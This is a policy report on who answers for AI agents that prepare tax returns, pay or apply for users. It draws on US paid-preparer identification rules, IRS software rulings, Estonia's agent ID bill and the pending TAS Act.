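# Accountable signatories for AI agents that file, pay and apply on behalf of users

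## What it means for an AI agent to sign, file or pay for someone

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as submitting a form or paying a bill, with little step-by-step direction. Unlike a chatbot that only explains a tax deduction, an agent can claim it. Companies now sell agents that prepare tax returns, buy goods and use websites on a customer's behalf. Governments, lawyers and AI researchers have responded by proposing that an agent carry a traceable identifier, that a named person or company be accountable for what it submits, or both.

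### What a signature does

On 29 April 2026, Instead (2026), a tax software company in San Francisco, announced agents that prepare tax returns for dozens or hundreds of taxpayers at a time, including building the workpapers and clearing the errors that the software's checks find. The agent also transmits the return to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). On its product page, *Tax Filing*, the company tells users, "You click file. The agent handles everything else."

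Suppose a freelance designer sends her income statements and a year of bank records through an agent of this kind. The agent treats half her rent as a business expense, fills in the forms and fixes a mismatch, and she clicks to approve. Two years later the IRS disallows the rent. In the ordinary sense the agent prepared the return, since it decided that the rent counted, but the IRS cannot question or fine software, so it has to look to whoever runs or built the agent. The designer authorised the filing, though she may have thought she was only approving the transmission of her figures, not a claim about her rent. She also vouches for the return, because American taxpayers sign under penalties of perjury, even though she may know less than anyone else in the chain about whether the rent qualifies.

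If she had gone to an accountant, a signature would have dealt with most of this. A signature identifies the signer, shows that they had authority to act, and attests that the contents are true. People rarely need to separate these functions because the same person usually performs all three, but that is no longer the case when an agent acts for someone.

Identification is the easiest to give to software. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to a car licence plate, which leads to a registered keeper whether or not the keeper was driving.

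In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects an agent's authority to depend on what the consumer delegated, expressly or by implication, and on whether the way they set up the agent gave third parties reason to rely on it. If the agent clicks through a website's terms, it is unclear whether the consumer had notice of them. A written power of attorney settles such points between humans. Précsényi (2026), in *Asserting the rule of law in tomorrow's agentic world*, slides for the International Telecommunication Union, marks the digital equivalent as "missing".

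Vendors differ most in how they handle attestation. Perplexity, an AI search company, tells users that its tax agent's output is for reference only and is not legal tax advice, PYMNTS reported. By contrast, Magnetic, a tax technology company, launched an agent in June 2026 with an accuracy guarantee for all returns, according to *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026). The guarantee is a promise to customers. It does not identify Magnetic to the tax authority or mean that a person has checked the rent.

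If a rule requires a "signature" from an agent without specifying what function the signature must serve, the agent will probably provide identification, because that is the easiest function to supply.

### The parties

The same few parties turn up in every version of the problem:

- The user is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, and whose name goes on the filing, payment or application.
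- The operator is the business that runs the agent as a service and offers it to users.
- The developer is the company that built the AI model or software on which the agent runs.
- The receiving body is the tax authority, court, bank, merchant or agency to which the agent submits something.
- An identifier is a number or cryptographic credential, attached to a submission, that leads back to whoever prepared or sent it.
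- An accountable signatory is the person or company that the submission names as answerable for its preparation, in addition to the user.

One company can be both operator and developer. When an accountant uses an agent to work on a client's return, the client is still the user, and the accountant is an obvious candidate for accountable signatory. Everyone proposing these rules wants users to remain responsible for their own returns. The dispute is over whether anyone should be accountable in addition to the user.

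### What agents do, and who presses the button

Tax returns are the best-documented filings, and most of the agents sold for preparing them do not submit returns to the tax authority. The agent from TaxGPT, an accounting software company, opens the accountant's own tax program in a browser, enters data and runs the checks as a person would, according to Accounting Today's *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return*. It then passes the return to a second agent for reconciliation, and a certified public accountant signs off, according to TechIntelPro's *TaxGPT Launches First Autonomous AI Tax Prep Agent* (2026). TaxGPT projects that a first draft will take 90% less time. If that is right, the accountant's review would be nearly all of the human work.

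The larger suppliers to accountants have adopted a similar arrangement. Thomson Reuters' *AI-native tax preparation* describes a workflow in which one agent extracts figures from the client's documents, and another applies calculations such as depreciation and resolves the errors. The preparer receives a return with only the items needing judgement left open, reviews it, and can then file it electronically. CCH Axcess, a rival product, added agents in October 2026, and O'Bannon (2026), in *CCH Axcess Adds Agentic AI for Tax Preparation*, likewise describes their work as a starting point for a professional's review. In the Thomson Reuters workflow, however, the software makes the first judgement about which items to leave for the preparer.

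Perplexity's agent involves no professional. The user uploads documents and answers questions about their finances, and the agent drafts a return on official IRS forms, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Launches AI Agent That Drafts Tax Returns*. The agent costs $17 a month. The user has to file the return, which presumably looks to the IRS like one the user prepared alone. Instead's product automates the most, leaving a human only to click.

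With payments, the human decision may come much earlier. Chan and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser to compare and buy products. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that Estonia's economy and industry minister, Liina Vahtras, has described agents that search for cheaper flights, choose a seat and pay, sometimes with card details the user has given them. The user's last deliberate act may then be typing in the card number. *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, an essay Vahtras wrote as head of Estonia's e-Residency programme, suggests finer settings, such as letting an agent prepare a payment but not approve it, or order only from named suppliers up to a fixed sum.

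An applicant asks the receiving body to grant something, and most examples of agents here involve the work that comes before the form. Vahtras told Estonian media that people use agents to review bank balances and mobile phone plans. Chan and colleagues foresee agents that help people decide what insurance to buy or which school to attend. The next step in each case is a form with statements about income, health or address that somebody has to vouch for. Estonian public services already let an accountant file a client's taxes and let an adult manage an elderly parent's affairs in the health portal. Vahtras thinks the same system of mandates could cover agents, but only "in principle" so far.

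The surveys on how common this is cover tax returns, and they measure help from AI of any kind rather than returns that an agent completed or sent. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026) is the most useful, because it asked people about a return they had already submitted. It surveyed 1,200 American filers on 23 and 24 March 2026 and found that 19% had used AI to help prepare their return, 11% for the first time. The rate was 30% among those aged 18 to 44 and 6% among those 55 and over. When asked how they had used AI or planned to, 20% of filers mentioned questions about tax rules, 18% deciding which deductions to claim and 18% checking the return for errors. The Center classes these uses as advice, not preparation. That seems too simple for deductions, because deciding which ones to claim is a large part of what people pay a preparer for.

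Other polls report lower use of AI or measure only willingness to use it. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,001 Americans from 25 to 27 February for the data company Qlik. Qlik's *Mid-Career Americans Emerge as AI-Power Users During the 2026 Tax Season* (2026) reports that 11% of those who had to file had used AI tools for tax help or planned to. Many of them would not yet have filed, which may explain part of the gap. Censuswide also polled more than 2,000 filers for Invoice Home, a supplier of invoice templates, this time about willingness. CPA Practice Advisor's *Most Taxpayers Trust Tax Pros Over AI for Tax Preparation, Survey Finds* reports that 37% said they would consider using AI over hiring a professional, down from 43% in 2025.

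### The versions of the proposal

Some proposals include only an identifier. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) wants the European Union to start building a dedicated digital identity infrastructure for AI agents. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, calls on policymakers to mandate traceability before harms force the courts to improvise. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, wanting it to be possible to tie an agent's actions to a legal person but saying explicitly that this need not be a requirement.

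Other proposals leave the submission as it is and make sure that somebody answers for it. The clearest example is California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, which stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan). A white paper from CodeX, Stanford's legal informatics centre, takes a similar position on civil lawsuits. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, summarise it as holding that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps still remain, especially for developers. Barring that argument also does not help a receiving body find the defendant.

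The third version combines the two, and Estonia has turned a form of it into a bill. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes" (Government of Estonia, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). He wanted it to be clear who acts for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible. Vahtras described a proposal in which a person would receive a registered number that could be linked to one or more agents, and would be liable for what those agents did. By October the government had narrowed the first stage to one agent per individual and excluded companies from it. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026).

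Estonia's plan extends its existing system of delegated authority and gives agents no legal personhood, as Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation*, correcting early headlines about legal rights for bots. In Vahtras's account, the user is liable, and neither the operator nor the developer becomes an accountable signatory. The Estonian designer would therefore be the only one accountable for her return, just like the American designer.

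*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) sets out three levels of registration, ranging from the first version to the third. Basic registration gives an agent only a unique identifier. Standard registration makes the agent a recognised legal object with defined attributes and gives legal protections to whoever registers it. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees money to pay claims, and a contract that sets how the parties will resolve disputes. Werbach relies on limited liability, rather than a government mandate, as the incentive to register. This differs greatly from Estonia's approach, where registering a code confirms that a person is liable.

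### The case for and the case against

The case for these rules is that they help people trace errors, deter misuse and seek redress. Vahtras points out that a person might send one invoice to the wrong customer, while an agent with access to the whole database could send it to thousands. Similarly, if one agent made the same mistake with the designer's rent on 5,000 tax returns, an identifier common to those returns would let the tax authority find the other 4,999. Chan and colleagues argue that malicious uses are harder to address when agents act anonymously, partly because one person can then pose as many. On redress, the Georgia Institute of Technology professors Mark Riedl and Deven Desai observe that a human agent who acts improperly can face a lawsuit or prosecution, while software has no equivalent exposure. Their paper is cited in ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia Aims to Be First to Give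 AI Agents Official Digital IDs*. Merchants and banks may also be more willing to deal with an agent if they know whom to pursue, much as identity checks on drivers reassure people who use ride-sharing apps.

One objection is that a register tying people to their agents' actions is also a record of what those people do, and somebody has to guard it. Chan and colleagues reply that only authorised parties need to see the identity, perhaps through a trusted intermediary. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, told the public broadcaster ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need authentication and signing as strong as a national ID card, and anything weaker, combined with broad authority, could lower security overall. Cybernetica sent the government 11 pages of such objections. Other critics dismissed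 the code as a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), a report in Estonia's Russian-language business press. Their suspicion has some basis, since responsibility in most countries already falls on whoever deploys the software, and a number that no official ever looks up adds little to that. People can also evade identification by stripping identifying data from a file, and an agent that works a browser as a human would may leave no obvious sign of itself. American tax officials already face a similar problem with "ghost preparers", who take money to prepare a return but leave off the signature and number that the law requires, so that it looks like the taxpayer's own work.

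## How the United States identifies paid tax preparers

The Tax Reform Act of 1976 required paid preparers to sign the returns they prepare and add an identifying number. For more than thirty years afterwards, the IRS could not determine how many preparers there were or which returns each had prepared, partly because it let them choose which identifying number to use.

### From several numbers to one

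By the 2000s, a preparer could put either a Social Security number or a Preparer Tax Identification Number (PTIN) on a client's return. The IRS gave PTINs free to preparers who wanted to keep their Social Security numbers private. Preparers who were self-employed or worked for a firm also had to give an Employer Identification Number, which identifies a business.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, tried to count preparers from these numbers. TIGTA's *Inadequate Data on Paid Preparers Impedes Effective Oversight* (2009) reports about 1.1 million different numbers on the 80.5 million returns that paid preparers had submitted by 12 July 2008. This was a poor guide to the number of preparers because the same person might use a Social Security number on some returns and a PTIN on others. About half the numbers appeared on fewer than six returns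 each, and some of those may have belonged to people who were not paid. Excluding all the numbers in this group left 575,539. Another 330,909 returns had no number.

The auditors then looked up a sample of 139 preparers in the IRS's records, which were spread over more than 20 unconnected systems. They found 93 of the 139 under more than one identifying number. The names differed between systems 45% of the time, and three preparers had entered their business number in the space for a Social Security number. TIGTA concluded that the IRS needed a single number for each preparer, and the IRS agreed in principle. A rule for AI agents could easily create the same problem, for example by letting operators identify themselves with a company number on one submission and a cryptographic key on the next.

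In 2009 the IRS proposed to combine compulsory registration of preparers with tests of their fitness to prepare returns. This history comes from Gupta Wessler's *Opening Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2025), which the law firm wrote for preparers suing the IRS, so it is one side's account. According to the brief, the IRS had supported nearly a dozen failed attempts in Congress to get this power before it decided that it had always had it.

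A September 2010 regulation required preparers to use a PTIN from January 2011. The IRS also planned a competency test and continuing education for all preparers except lawyers, certified public accountants and enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS). Preparers would renew their PTINs each year, which would let the IRS confirm that they were still competent and suitable. Under this plan a PTIN would have worked as a licence, because the IRS could have refused one to anybody who failed the test.

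### *Loving v. IRS*

The IRS based the tests and the education requirement on an 1884 statute that lets the Treasury regulate the "practice" of people who represent others before it. Sabina Loving and two other independent preparers sued, arguing that preparing a return is not practice of this kind. They won in the trial court in 2013, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that decision in February 2014.

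The appeals court held that a representative has legal authority to act for a taxpayer and bind them, and that practice before the Treasury means something like arguing a client's case in an audit or an appeal. A preparer helps the taxpayer complete a form but cannot bind them. By this reasoning, an AI agent that negotiated with the IRS over a disputed deduction would be closer to a representative than one that only filled in the return.

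The ruling ended the tests and the compulsory education, but preparers still had to obtain and use a PTIN. That duty comes from a different statute, which Congress enacted in 1976 to make preparers identify themselves. The IRS had treated identification and qualification as one programme, but only identification had its own statute. A legislature that wants whoever signs for an AI agent to be both identified and qualified would be wise to authorise both requirements explicitly.

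The IRS replaced the compulsory scheme with a voluntary one, the Annual Filing Season Program. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, describes the program in a recommendation to Congress, *Authorize the IRS to Establish Minimum Competency Standards*. Preparers without credentials take 18 hours of courses a year, including a refresher course with an examination, and receive a certificate that they can presumably show to clients. The Taxpayer Advocate Service considers the program less rigorous than the 2011 scheme, and most of the intended preparers have not joined.

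### The dispute over the fee

When the IRS made the PTIN compulsory, it also began to charge for it. A new number cost $64.25 and each annual renewal $63. Of each fee, $50 went to the IRS and the rest to Accenture, the contractor that ran the registration system. The IRS had set its share to cover the whole regulatory programme, including the parts that the court later struck down in *Loving*. After that ruling, the IRS cut its share to $33, while Accenture's rose to $17.

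Preparers sued over the fee in 2014, and the case became a class action for more than 700,000 people and businesses. In 2017 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the IRS had no authority to charge for a PTIN and ordered it to stop. The D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling in 2019. A general statute on user fees allows federal agencies to charge for a service or thing of value, and the court found that a PTIN qualified because it spared preparers from putting their Social Security numbers on clients' returns. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Montrois v. United States* (2019), the court also found that the IRS had justified the fee on grounds independent of those rejected in *Loving*.

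The court had not decided whether the amount of the fee was fair. The Tax Adviser's *IRS must refund excessive PTIN fees it charged* reports that in 2023 the district court found the fee excessive for every year from 2011 to 2017 and told the IRS to work out a refund. The fee could pay for issuing and maintaining the numbers. According to the preparers' brief, it could also pay for some investigation of ghost preparers, but not for checks on applicants' suitability.

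Separating these costs a decade later was difficult. The IRS told the court that it lacked access to Accenture's cost data, so it counted the sentences in Accenture's contract, calculated the share describing work it could not charge for, and reduced the fee by that percentage. For the 2011–15 contract, the reduction was 88 cents per fee. The district court accepted most of the IRS's overall calculation in 2024 and entered a partial final judgment in March 2025. Both sides appealed, and in October 2025 the preparers asked for a full refund. In July 2025, the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of a separate challenge as a duplicate (Farrell, 2025, *DC Circ. Affirms Toss Of Tax Pros' PTIN User Fee Challenge*).

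The IRS could still require the number during most of this litigation, so the dispute has damaged the register's finances more than its use. A government that plans to fund a register of AI agents from fees could avoid much of this trouble by stating in the law which costs the fee may cover, and by keeping separate accounts for issuing identifiers and for vetting applicants.

### What the marks on a return prove

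Suppose the freelance designer takes her records to a small tax shop instead of an AI agent. The shop's owner decides that half the designer's rent counts as a business expense, an intern types in the figures from her bank statements, and the shop e-files the return with the IRS.

The designer's signature shows that she vouches for the return, but not who decided to deduct the rent.

The IRS can identify a paid preparer from the section of the return where the preparer must sign and enter a Preparer Tax Identification Number (PTIN). According to the IRS guidance page *Do I need a PTIN?*, the person who signs has primary responsibility for the overall accuracy of the return. For example, an intern at a tax firm who only types up a return that the owner prepares and signs doesn't need a PTIN. If the intern prepared the whole return and the owner reviewed and signed it, both would need PTINs,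 but only the owner's name would appear. The return therefore identifies the preparer who takes responsibility, and may leave out others who did much of the work.

The IRS gives each preparer a PTIN, which nobody else may use. Applicants must be at least 18 and generally have to supply a Social Security number, so the IRS knows who owns each PTIN. If the IRS disallows the designer's rent deduction, it can search for other returns with the same PTIN and see whether the owner made the same claim for other clients. The PTIN is weaker evidence that the owner prepared this return, because a dishonest preparer could copy somebody else's number from an old return.

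The third mark, the Electronic Filing Identification Number (EFIN), travels with the data when the shop transmits the return. It identifies the firm or individual that the IRS has approved to file electronically. It does not identify whoever made the decision about the rent, and a company that only formats and transmits returns needs an EFIN but no PTIN. In a small shop the same person may hold both, which makes them easy to confuse. They differ in ways that matter to anyone copying the system:

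| | PTIN | EFIN |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies | the individual who prepared the return | the firm or individual authorised to transmit it |
| Who can hold one | individuals only | individuals or firms |
| Checks before issue | identity, but no test of tax knowledge | suitability checks, including a limited criminal background check |
| Can the IRS revoke it for misconduct? | no | yes, in some circumstances |
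| Fee | yes | none |

The party that sends the return faces stricter checks than the one that decides what goes on it. The designer can therefore learn from a PTIN that the IRS has a record of the owner, but not whether the owner understands the rules on deducting rent. The Taxpayer Advocate Service points out that federal law sets no competency or licensing requirement for paid preparers. Some states do, but in most states anybody can start preparing returns for money.

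This system suits software poorly because neither an AI agent nor the company that operates it can hold a PTIN, although the company could apply for an EFIN. The paid preparer section has room for a firm's details, but they go alongside an individual preparer's. If an operator's agent prepared the designer's return without a human professional, the IRS could use the EFIN to identify the company that transmitted it, but nobody at that company would have an obvious reason to sign as the preparer. Putting an employee's PTIN on thousands of returns that the employee had never read would fill the space, but the signature would mean little.

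### How many preparers there are

The most recent full count comes from *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. More than 85 million individual taxpayers, or 57%, used a paid preparer in fiscal year 2024. About 870,000 people had obtained or renewed a Preparer Tax Identification Number (PTIN) for 2025.

Of those, 295,751 were tax practitioners, mostly certified public accountants and enrolled agents. Another 55,619 had no credential but took part in the voluntary programme. The remaining 519,306, about 60% of the total, had no credential and did not take part. About one in ten preparers without credentials had joined the programme, which suggests that few think an IRS certificate brings in enough clients to justify 18 hours of courses.

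These figures are much better than anything the IRS had in 2009. The difference between the 870,000 and TIGTA's 1.1 million doesn't show that preparers are disappearing, since TIGTA counted identifying numbers and some people had several. The IRS can now match a return to one registered individual if the preparer fills in the number honestly. However, GAO reports that by December 2025 the IRS had still not put in place an agency-wide strategy for dealing with preparers. In June 2025, IRS officials had said that staff cuts and a reorganisation prevented them from doing so.

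The count also leaves out ghost preparers, who do not sign the return or give a valid PTIN. According to the IRS, some encourage clients to claim credits they do not qualify for, and some try to steal the refund.

IRS officials told GAO that the 85 million returns do not include those prepared by ghosts, who leave the preparer's section blank. The register of PTINs cannot be relied on to include these preparers, because a ghost may never have applied for a PTIN. Some ghosts may hold a valid PTIN and use it on most of their returns, but omit it from those they do not want to answer for. They would be counted among the 870,000 people, but the returns without their PTIN would be missing from the 85 million.

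The 330,909 returns without a preparer's number in TIGTA's audit do not measure how common ghost preparers are, because TIGTA examined only returns that the IRS had already recognised as the work of paid preparers. The more successful ghost preparers leave no sign that there was a preparer.

Consumer AI agents will make a blank preparer section harder to interpret, because a return drafted by Perplexity's agent presumably has one too. An official who sees an unusual deduction on such a return cannot tell whether it came from the taxpayer, a dishonest preparer or software that may have suggested it to many other people.

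### The bills in Congress

Since *Loving*, the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations have each asked Congress to let the Treasury set minimum standards for preparers. GAO recommended the same in 2014 and 2022. Opponents say federal regulation would burden the honest majority of preparers. *Improved IRS oversight of tax preparers could benefit taxpayers, says GAO report* (Don't Mess With Taxes, 2026) describes this objection but favours more oversight.

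Two House bills in the current Congress, H.R. 1983 and H.R. 6323, would give the Treasury authority to regulate paid preparers. Neither had become law as of GAO's February 2026 report. Mike Crapo, the Republican chair of the Senate Finance Committee, and Ron Wyden, its senior Democrat, published a draft of a broader bill, the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, in January 2025 and introduced it as S. 3931 on 26 February 2026. In the announcement, Wyden said there were "zero minimum standards" for the preparers on whom millions of Americans rely (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

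As introduced, the bill would set minimum requirements for preparers, raise the penalties for failing to provide a valid PTIN, and create criminal penalties for wilful violations. Accounting Today's *Senate committee drafts wide-ranging tax administration bill* reports that the committee's draft would make it a felony to wilfully omit a PTIN, or to wilfully use an invalid one or somebody else's. If a preparer altered a return after the client had reviewed and signed it, the draft would also treat the altered document as a return for the purpose of penalising the preparer. This provision could also matter for AI agents that change a figure to clear an error after the user has clicked to approve.

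The National Association of Tax Professionals, which represents preparers, supports the bill and welcomed a continuing education requirement tied to PTIN eligibility (NATP, 2026). That requirement would restore by statute part of what the court struck down in *Loving*. According to Skeete's *TAS Act*, a short summary for a civics education site, the Senate version would also let the IRS revoke preparers' PTINs. If that is accurate, it would close one of the main gaps between the PTIN and the EFIN.

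The bill's number has changed, so a search for S. 3931 will miss the latest action. The Finance Committee approved the bill 26 to 1 on 30 July 2026, with only Elizabeth Warren opposed (EY, 2026), and then reported it to the full Senate as S. 5441. On 30 September the Senate put the text into H.R. 5349, a narrower Tax Court bill that the House had already passed, and approved it without objection. Erb (2026) explains in *IRS Reform Bill Clears Senate Without Objection, Waits For House* that this means the bill does not have to start over in the House, although the House must still agree to the new text before it can go to the president.

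House members had already left Washington for the election campaign when the Senate voted. On 10 November, the day after they were due back, business groups sent House leaders a letter urging them to pass the bill quickly, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition in Support of the TAS Act* (2026). Congress was still working towards the reform on 4 December, according to Jennings's *Imagine a New Taxpayer Experience* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress finishes work on it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

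## Deciding which acts of an agent need a named signatory

American tax law requires a preparer's signature on some returns and not others, and a rule for AI agents would need a similar distinction. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 301.7701–15* (2011) defines a preparer as somebody who prepares all or a substantial portion of a return for compensation, and excludes people who only type, copy or give other mechanical help. The definition therefore depends on payment, judgement about the law, and share of the work. A drafter could add tests for the money or legal effect at stake and for the number of submissions that one operator makes.

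### Payment

Payment is the easiest of these to check. Someone who prepares a neighbour's return without any agreement about payment is not a preparer, even if the neighbour gives a small present afterwards. The regulation also exempts volunteers in IRS-sponsored programmes, and clinics for low-income taxpayers unless they charge separately for returns.

Payment is harder to identify when the helper is software. A subscription to a general AI assistant covers many tasks, of which a tax return may be one, and a company can give an agent away to win customers for another product. A separate set of tax rules, which penalises the misuse of taxpayers' information, avoids this problem by covering anybody in the business of helping with returns, whether or not they charge. *Penalty for disclosure or use of tax return information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the example of a brokerage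 that offers its clients free tax software. For AI agents, operating as a business is probably a better test than payment, because it would include free commercial agents and still exclude the helpful neighbour.

### Mechanical help and substantive determinations

A substantive determination is a decision about how the law applies to someone's facts. Two examples in the regulation show how it differs from mechanical help. In the first, a firm that processes a client's payroll figures and files the employment tax return is not a preparer, even though it signs the return with the client's authorisation. In the second, the firm also advises the client on whether its workers are employees or independent contractors, which makes it a preparer even though the return might look identical.

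Anyone who gives a taxpayer enough information and advice to make completing the rest of the return "largely a mechanical or clerical matter" is a preparer, even if the taxpayer fills in the form.

The same distinction works fairly well for payments and applications. Paying an invoice the user has approved is clerical, but choosing the supplier is a decision made for the user. On a benefits form, copying an address is clerical, while deciding whether a lodger counts as part of the household is not. The distinction can be hard to apply because an agent does both kinds of work in one pass, and some decisions look like data entry. For example, an agent that sorts the freelance designer's bank transactions into business and personal has already decided much of what she will deduct.

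### Share of the work, and money at stake

A single entry can be a substantial portion of a return if enough of the tax depends on it. Anyone who advises on whether to include an entry, or how large it should be, counts as having prepared it. For preparers who do not sign, the regulation excludes amounts under $10,000, as well as amounts under $400,000 that are also less than 20% of an individual's adjusted gross income. Before 2009 the dollar thresholds were $2,000 and $100,000, according to the 2008 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

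Suppose the designer pays $24,000 in rent, deducts half of it and reports an adjusted gross income of $70,000. The $12,000 deduction is more than $10,000 but only 17% of her income, so a consultant who only advised her to claim it would not be a preparer. That seems reasonable for one consultant with one client. If an agent gave the same advice on 5,000 similar returns, the deductions would come to $60 million, but the operator would still not be a preparer of any of them, because the regulation adds up the entries within each return and not across returns.

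Requiring a signatory only above a minimum amount would also miss advice to leave something out. Jiaxing Huang's foreign parents gave her money in 2015 and 2016. TurboTax, the tax program she used, told users they didn't have to report gifts of money. This was wrong for large gifts from abroad, and the IRS assessed penalties of $62,496 and $28,743 because she had filed a disclosure form late, according to Parker Tax Publishing's *Reasonable Cause Defense Based on Bad TurboTax Advice Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The advice produced no entry on her return, so there was no amount to compare with a minimum. For applications and court filings, which often contain no sum of money, it would make more sense to base the requirement on what the user could lose if the submission is wrong.

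### Number of submissions

The IRS already uses a count to decide which tax preparers must file electronically. According to Tax Notes, the requirement generally applies to preparers who handle 11 or more income tax returns, and a firm must add together the returns of all its members. Otherwise a firm could avoid the requirement by dividing its work among people who each stayed below 11. A rule for agents would need to add up submissions across brand names and related companies for the same reason.

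A rule that requires a signatory above a set number of submissions covers an agent that repeats one mistake on thousands of returns. It is little help with a single disastrous filing. It also fails when thousands of people each run their own copy of a program, because each person makes only one submission.

### Revenue Ruling 85-189

The IRS applied its definition to software in three 1985 revenue rulings. A revenue ruling is the IRS's published view of how the law applies to a particular set of facts.

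In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-189* (1985), a company, X, sold a program for completing individual tax returns for 1983, and a customer, A, used it without help from X. The program explained what counted as income, which items were deductible and whom A could claim as a dependant. After A typed in the figures, the program determined which deductions and credits A qualified for, calculated the amounts and printed the figures for every line of the return.

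X had failed to update the program for a change in the law. For 1983, a taxpayer who claimed an investment credit on new property had to subtract half the credit from the property's value before calculating depreciation. If A had claimed a $1,000 credit on a $10,000 machine, for example, depreciation should have been calculated on $9,500. The program instead used the full value, which would have been correct for 1982. The IRS examined A's return in 1984 and found that the error had understated the tax.

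The IRS held that X had prepared A's return, even though nobody at X had reviewed the return or entered a figure on it. X had given "substantive tax instructions" in the program, which applied the depreciation rule to the facts that A supplied. X could therefore face a penalty if the understatement resulted from negligence or intentional disregard of the rules. Before imposing the negligence penalty, the IRS would consider the kind of error, how often X made errors, how much they mattered and X's office practice. X could also face penalties for cashing a customer's refund cheque or unlawfully disclosing a customer's tax information.

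Besides signing the return and putting their identifying number on it, preparers had to supply the taxpayer with a copy, keep a copy or a list of clients, and keep records of the preparers they employed. The law waived the penalties for neglecting any of these duties if there was reasonable cause. The IRS found reasonable cause here because X "had no involvement with the actual preparation of the return".

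So X counted as a preparer of the return for one purpose but not for another. The logic is awkward, but the compromise was sensible, since a company that sold a program could hardly sign returns it never saw. An operator that runs an agent on its own servers, however, receives the user's documents, chooses the entries through its software, and may transmit the result. The ruling therefore helps support treating such an operator as a preparer, but it gives little reason to leave the operator's name off the return.

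### Rulings 85-187 and 85-188

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-187* (1985) involves the same depreciation error, but X ran a computer service for accountants and lawyers. An accountant studied a client's information, decided how to classify the income and which deductions to allow, and sent X a worksheet. X returned a completed tax return, which the accountant signed. The IRS held that both were preparers. Only the accountant had to sign and give a number, because the accountant had primary responsibility for the return as a whole and had engaged X, but X could still face a penalty for the error.

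*Rev. Rul. 85-188* (IRS, 1985) considers a farmers' credit cooperative that sold its members a data system producing various business records, including a completed schedule of farm income and expenses. The cooperative was a tax preparer only if that schedule made up a substantial portion of the member's return. Charging one standard fee for the whole system did not change this, so an AI company probably could not avoid a similar rule by pointing out that its subscription covers more than taxes. An employee who helped members with the system was also a preparer, but only if the employee decided what was deductible.

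Neither the cooperative nor the employee had to sign, since neither was responsible for the whole return. However, when the cooperative was a preparer, it had to give the member a copy of the schedule and keep a list of everyone it had prepared one for. An investigator who found an error on one farmer's schedule could use the list to find the other farmers, even though the returns did not identify the cooperative.

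### Whether the rulings still stand

The IRS rewrote the regulation in December 2008. Its *Tax Return Preparer Penalties Under Sections 6694 and 6695* (2008), which made the change, lists five notices from 2007 and 2008 as obsolete, but not the three rulings. The provision about advice that leaves only clerical work survived almost word for word, and a rule applicable from January 2025, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Tax return preparer* (2025), still refers to the 2008 definition. The rulings therefore appear to stand, although the text they interpret has changed in important ways.

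Ruling 85-187 relied partly on the phrases "employs (or engages)" and "persons acting in concert" to show that one return could have several preparers. Both phrases have since been removed, but its conclusion probably still holds because the regulation now recognises both preparers who sign and preparers who do not. Ruling 85-188 is partly out of date because it excluded the employer's quarterly payroll return, and Congress extended the definition of a preparer to employment taxes in 2007.

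The present regulation defines the signing preparer as an individual. X is a company, so it might not have to sign today, whereas in 1985 it needed a reason not to. The test for a substantial portion has also changed. The IRS used to compare the length, complexity and tax effect of a part with those of the whole return. It now asks whether the helper knew, or should have known, that a substantial share of the tax depended on that part. A company that only answers questions and never sees the return could argue that it had no way to know.

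### How the law treats consumer tax software in practice

Despite ruling 85-189, the IRS counts people who use consumer software as having prepared their own returns. The law firm Mitchell Williams cites IRS statistics showing more than 52.7 million self-prepared returns filed electronically for 2016, and says many of those taxpayers undoubtedly used software. When the IRS proposed required registration for preparers, its *Return Preparer Review* (2009) dealt with software in a separate recommendation.

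Software companies have some duties of their own. The privacy rules count anyone whose business is developing tax software as a "tax return preparer", but only for the purposes of those rules, and the definition is broad enough to cover a secretary who types figures into a computer. Developers of electronic filing software must also pass IRS tests and promptly correct any error that causes the IRS to reject a return, according to the IRS's *Software Developers* page. X's mistake might well have passed these checks, since a return can be complete and correctly formatted and still apply last year's depreciation rule.

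Courts have mostly treated tax software as the taxpayer's own tool. In one case, a Ms Lam compared herself to Timothy Geithner, then Treasury Secretary, who had also blamed TurboTax for his tax mistakes. The Tax Court accepted that her errors were honest but upheld the penalties, as TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects Geithner Defense* (2010) reports. She had misused the software, which was not itself at fault. Taxpayers who give a paid preparer all the necessary information can generally avoid a penalty for the preparer's mistake, unless the mistake was obvious, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest*.

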